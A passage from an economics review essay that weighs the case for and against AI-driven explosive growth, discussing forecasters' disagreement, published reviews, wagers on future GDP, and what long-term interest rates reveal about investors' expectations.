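Asterisk's explanation is that the arguments are weak and people start from very different beliefs. Suppose an argument is twice as likely to come up if explosive growth is on its way as if it isn't. By Bayes' rule, someone who started at 2.5 per cent should move to about 5 per cent, and someone who started at 25 per cent should move to 40. To bring the superforecasters from 2.5 per cent to the experts' 25 per cent, the evidence would have to be 13 times as likely in a world heading for explosive growth. A growth model cannot provide evidence that strong. Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for instance, include both near-normal growth and a singularity, so they are consistent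 with either side's forecast.

I find this persuasive as an account of the stalemate, though it does not show which starting point is better.

It is reasonable to assign a low starting probability to something that has never happened worldwide, but also to have some doubt about a rule that has held for only 150 years.

### Two earlier reviews

Two long reviews shaped much of the modern debate. Davidson concluded in 2021 that explosive growth was a serious possibility this century, as were ordinary growth and stagnation. In 2023 Erdil and Besiroglu put the chance of widespread automation followed by explosive growth by 2100 at about even. The median AI expert in the 2022 tournament had given half that probability to growth half as fast.

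Erdil and Besiroglu treated regulation, the speed of automation and physical bottlenecks as major uncertainties. Regulation would have to be nearly worldwide to prevent explosive growth permanently. If countries that produce 95 per cent of world output restricted AI and grew by 2 per cent a year, while the rest grew by 30 per cent, the permissive countries would produce 37 per cent of world output after ten years and 87 per cent after twenty. But the restrictive countries could slow the others a great deal by refusing to sell them chips and materials. A political reaction is also quite likely. In the Kent Clark Center's *AI and growth*, a poll of leading American economists, Kenneth Judd comments that AI could increase the variance of GDP per person, and that this could lead to policies that slow progress.

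Slow adoption matters most if AI brings a one-off gain. A tenfold rise in output means growth of 26 per cent a year if it takes ten years, and under 5 per cent if it takes fifty. If growth is self-reinforcing, slow adoption delays the acceleration without preventing it. Physical limits are more likely to end explosive growth than to stop it from starting, as in the models with fixed land.

Foundation for American Innovation's *The limits to explosive growth* objects that both reviews rely on a knife-edge assumption. If machines and other inputs that the economy can accumulate have even slightly diminishing returns, output never becomes infinite. This objection is strong against a literal singularity but weaker against fast growth, since the models with fixed land allow long-run growth of 20 per cent a year despite diminishing returns.

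### The case against double-digit growth soon

Moll and Imas make a narrower claim than the one the two reviews dispute. They accept that AI's capabilities are exploding, but consider growth above 10 per cent extremely unlikely in the next 10 to 15 years and regard 4 to 5 per cent as a more reasonable baseline. They take no position on 2080 or 2100, so their view is compatible with even odds of explosive growth by 2100.

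They recommend thinking about levels before growth rates. Being twice as rich in 15 years sounds like a lot, but takes growth of only 4.7 per cent a year. Growth of 16.6 per cent would make people ten times as rich in 15 years and a hundred times as rich in 30. This check is useful, but it relies on intuitions formed in slow-growing economies. China's output rose more than 30-fold in the four decades after 1979. In Asterisk's *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Tamay Besiroglu likewise points to the many cases of double-digit growth in countries catching up with richer ones. But those countries could copy existing technology, which the leading economies cannot do.

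In their view, double-digit growth requires all of the following:

- AI automates work quickly and across the whole economy.
- People keep spending heavily on the things that AI automates.
- Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
- AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy much economic value.
- AI automates research, and technology improves explosively.

Epoch AI's *AI and explosive growth redux* gives the best reply on automation. In the GATE model, growth can exceed 20 per cent when AI has automated only 30 per cent of tasks, and can exceed 30 per cent when it has automated 50 to 70 per cent. Growth that fast may therefore not require automating the whole economy. But GATE also puts the best level of AI investment in 2025 at about $25 trillion, roughly 60 times what the five largest American technology companies spent that year, and a model with that much investment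 will make automation look fast.

The condition on spending matters because statisticians weight each product's growth by its share of spending. Suppose the output of automated goods grows by 40 per cent a year and everything else by 2 per cent. If people spend a quarter of their money on automated goods, the economy grows by 11.5 per cent. If that share falls to 5 per cent because the goods have become cheap, growth falls to 3.9 per cent. Moll and Imas expect people to keep paying for messy jobs, scarce physical inputs and services whose value lies in the human relationship. In *Why we won't live in an 'AI economy'* (Bennett School of Public Policy, 2026), Diane Coyle adds that economists have mostly studied how AI could raise productivity and have seldom asked what people would want the extra output for.

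Coey replies that companies will aim their research at whatever is still expensive. Investment could also keep automated goods' share of spending high, because firms would buy robots and chips even if households had all the software they wanted. Both replies are sound in the long run. But the spending condition still seems the hardest of the five to meet within 15 years, because a few large sectors, such as health care and housing, are enough to hold the average down.

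A shortage of investment is more likely to be the obstacle than a lack of buyers, since owners can invest the income they do not consume, and governments can redistribute it. Wachter and Wachter put the five companies' capital spending at 2.4 per cent of American GDP in 2026 and 3.4 per cent in 2027. In Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, where growth reaches 15 per cent, extra investment averages more than half of GDP.

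Cyber incidents would have to keep getting worse to hold growth down for long. An attack that destroyed 5 per cent of output would cut growth by about five percentage points that year, but growth would then rise as output recovered. Growth might slow more if banks, hospitals and power companies were too cautious to connect AI to important systems.

Explosive progress in research is not strictly necessary. The extreme scenario has almost no feedback from research, and an AK economy with a saving rate of 20 per cent grows by more than 10 per cent a year once A exceeds 0.75. Without explosive research progress, though, the other conditions have to contribute more to growth.

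The five conditions are also correlated. If they were independent and each had a 70 per cent chance of holding, the chance of all five holding would be 17 per cent. But AI good enough to automate research would probably automate much other work too, so the true figure would be higher. The argument is strongest for the next few years, when firms would have to build most of the necessary equipment, and weaker towards the end of the 15 years.

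Moll and Imas suspect that AI insiders extrapolate from their own surroundings, want to believe in fast growth, or are attracted by the mathematics. Economists could equally be suspected of extrapolating from their surroundings, since they have spent their careers studying economies that grow by 2 per cent a year.

### Bets

Moll has bet on his view. *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sets out the terms, which were agreed in August. The fast-growth side wins if American GDP per person in any quarter up to the end of 2033 is at least 15 per cent above the highest level recorded at least a year earlier. As in Erdil and Besiroglu's definition, a rebound from a recession does not count. The philosopher William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 on fast growth against $240,000 from Moll and Andrew Ho.

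At these odds of four to one, fast growth is a fair bet for someone who gives it a 20 per cent chance. It does not follow that either side believes 20 per cent. Moll's side should think the chance is lower, and the other side should think it is higher. The fast-growth side would also collect in a world where people are much richer and an extra dollar matters less. If a dollar were worth half as much to them then, they would need a probability of 33 per cent to break even. (MacAskill's winnings would go to charity, so his calculation is different.)

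Moll would win even if growth reached 14 per cent, so his winning would not confirm the 4 to 5 per cent baseline either. Marginal Revolution's *A Big Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026) sides with him but regards the disagreement as genuine on both sides.

Other bets run longer. *Explosive Growth Bet*, a post on Bryan Caplan's blog Bet On It, describes one between Matthew Barnett and Ted Sanders on whether world output will exceed 130 per cent of its previous yearly peak by 2043. Barnett also wins if energy consumption, which is easier to measure than output, passes the same threshold. Caplan expects to lose an earlier AI bet to Barnett but offers to bet against him on growth. In *My Feast-or-Famine AI Bet with Holden Karnofsky*, Caplan explains that he expects AI to take decades to have its full effect, as electricity did.

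### The interest-rate test

Far more money is at stake in the bond market. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) argue that real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates should rise if investors expect AI either to cause explosive growth or to kill everyone. People who expect to be much richer, or to die, have less reason to save, so borrowers have to offer them higher rates.

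The saving formula used earlier for the AK economy, known as the Euler equation, makes this exact. If an extra dollar is worth half as much to people when their consumption doubles, it becomes

1 + r = (1 + θ)(1 + g),

where r is the real interest rate, θ is impatience and g is the growth of consumption. With θ at 1 per cent and growth at 2 per cent, the interest rate is 3 per cent. Someone who expects to spend $65,000 next year instead of $50,000 has a g of 30 per cent, and would lend only at 31 per cent.

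However, nobody is certain about explosive growth, and this uncertainty greatly changes the result. The following table shows the yield on a 30-year bond if consumption grows by 2 per cent a year for ten years, after which the growth rate either stays at 2 per cent or jumps to 30 per cent.

| Chance of explosive growth after ten years | Real yield on a 30-year bond |
|---|---|
| 0% | 3.0% |
| 10% | 3.4% |
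| 20% | 3.8% |
| 50% | 5.4% |
| 80% | 8.6% |
| 100% | 21.1% |

The yield rises slowly at first because the bond is still valuable if growth stays normal. If growth is explosive, people are over 200 times as rich and hardly care about the repayment, so a 20 per cent chance of explosive growth lowers the bond's price by about 20 per cent. Spread over 30 years, this adds only three quarters of a percentage point to the yield. A 20 per cent chance of extinction would have almost the same effect.

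In 2025 the American government's 30-year inflation-linked bonds yielded around 2.5 per cent. A yield that low suggests that investors are not confident of explosive growth within a decade or two. But nobody knows what the yield would be without AI. If that figure is uncertain by one percentage point, we cannot tell from the yield whether investors put the chance of explosive growth at zero or at about one in four.

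When Chow and colleagues first proposed the test, they inferred from low 30- to 50-year rates that transformative AI was probably decades away or that markets were badly wrong. The table suggests that investors may instead have taken fast growth seriously but thought it unlikely.

Chow and colleagues have evidence that the mechanism works. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real interest rates have been associated with faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. These periods overlap, so the data contain far fewer independent cases than data points, and none comes close to 30 per cent growth. Chow and colleagues prefer bonds to shares as an indicator because faster growth raises both future profits and the interest rate at which investors discount them, so share prices could rise or fall.

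Markets have responded to AI news in the opposite direction. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined 30 major model releases between November 2022 and December 2025. Long-term yields fell around the releases and stayed lower for weeks. This happened mainly after releases that forecasters saw as good news about AI progress. In the simple version of the test, this would mean that better AI made investors expect slower growth.

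It could also mean that AI makes the future less certain. *Does AI raise or lower neutral rates*, by the large bond investor PIMCO, suggests that people may save more as a precaution and that markets may expect healthier government finances. Using a model, Wachter and Wachter infer from AI investment and share prices that long-run growth will average about 7 per cent a year, but with so much risk that the safe interest rate rises by only half a percentage point. The extra return that investors demand for holding shares rises by about three points.

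Average growth may also be the wrong measure for most savers. A worker who expects AI to halve their income within ten years has a g of about −7 per cent a year, and would lend money even at an interest rate well below zero. In the models where output soars and wages fall, many people would therefore want to save more. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) makes the related objection that economic growth can take different forms. If it brought new goods, such as treatments that extend life, even rich people might want to save money to buy them.

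Other forces could push rates up. *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations* (Maresca, 2025) models households that compete to build wealth before transformative AI arrives, because wealth will determine who benefits from it. In the model, this competition could raise one-year interest rates to 10 to 16 per cent well before any breakthrough. Rates that high would be difficult to explain without AI, but low rates are compatible with slow growth, with a modest chance of explosive growth, and with fast growth that most savers do not expect to share.
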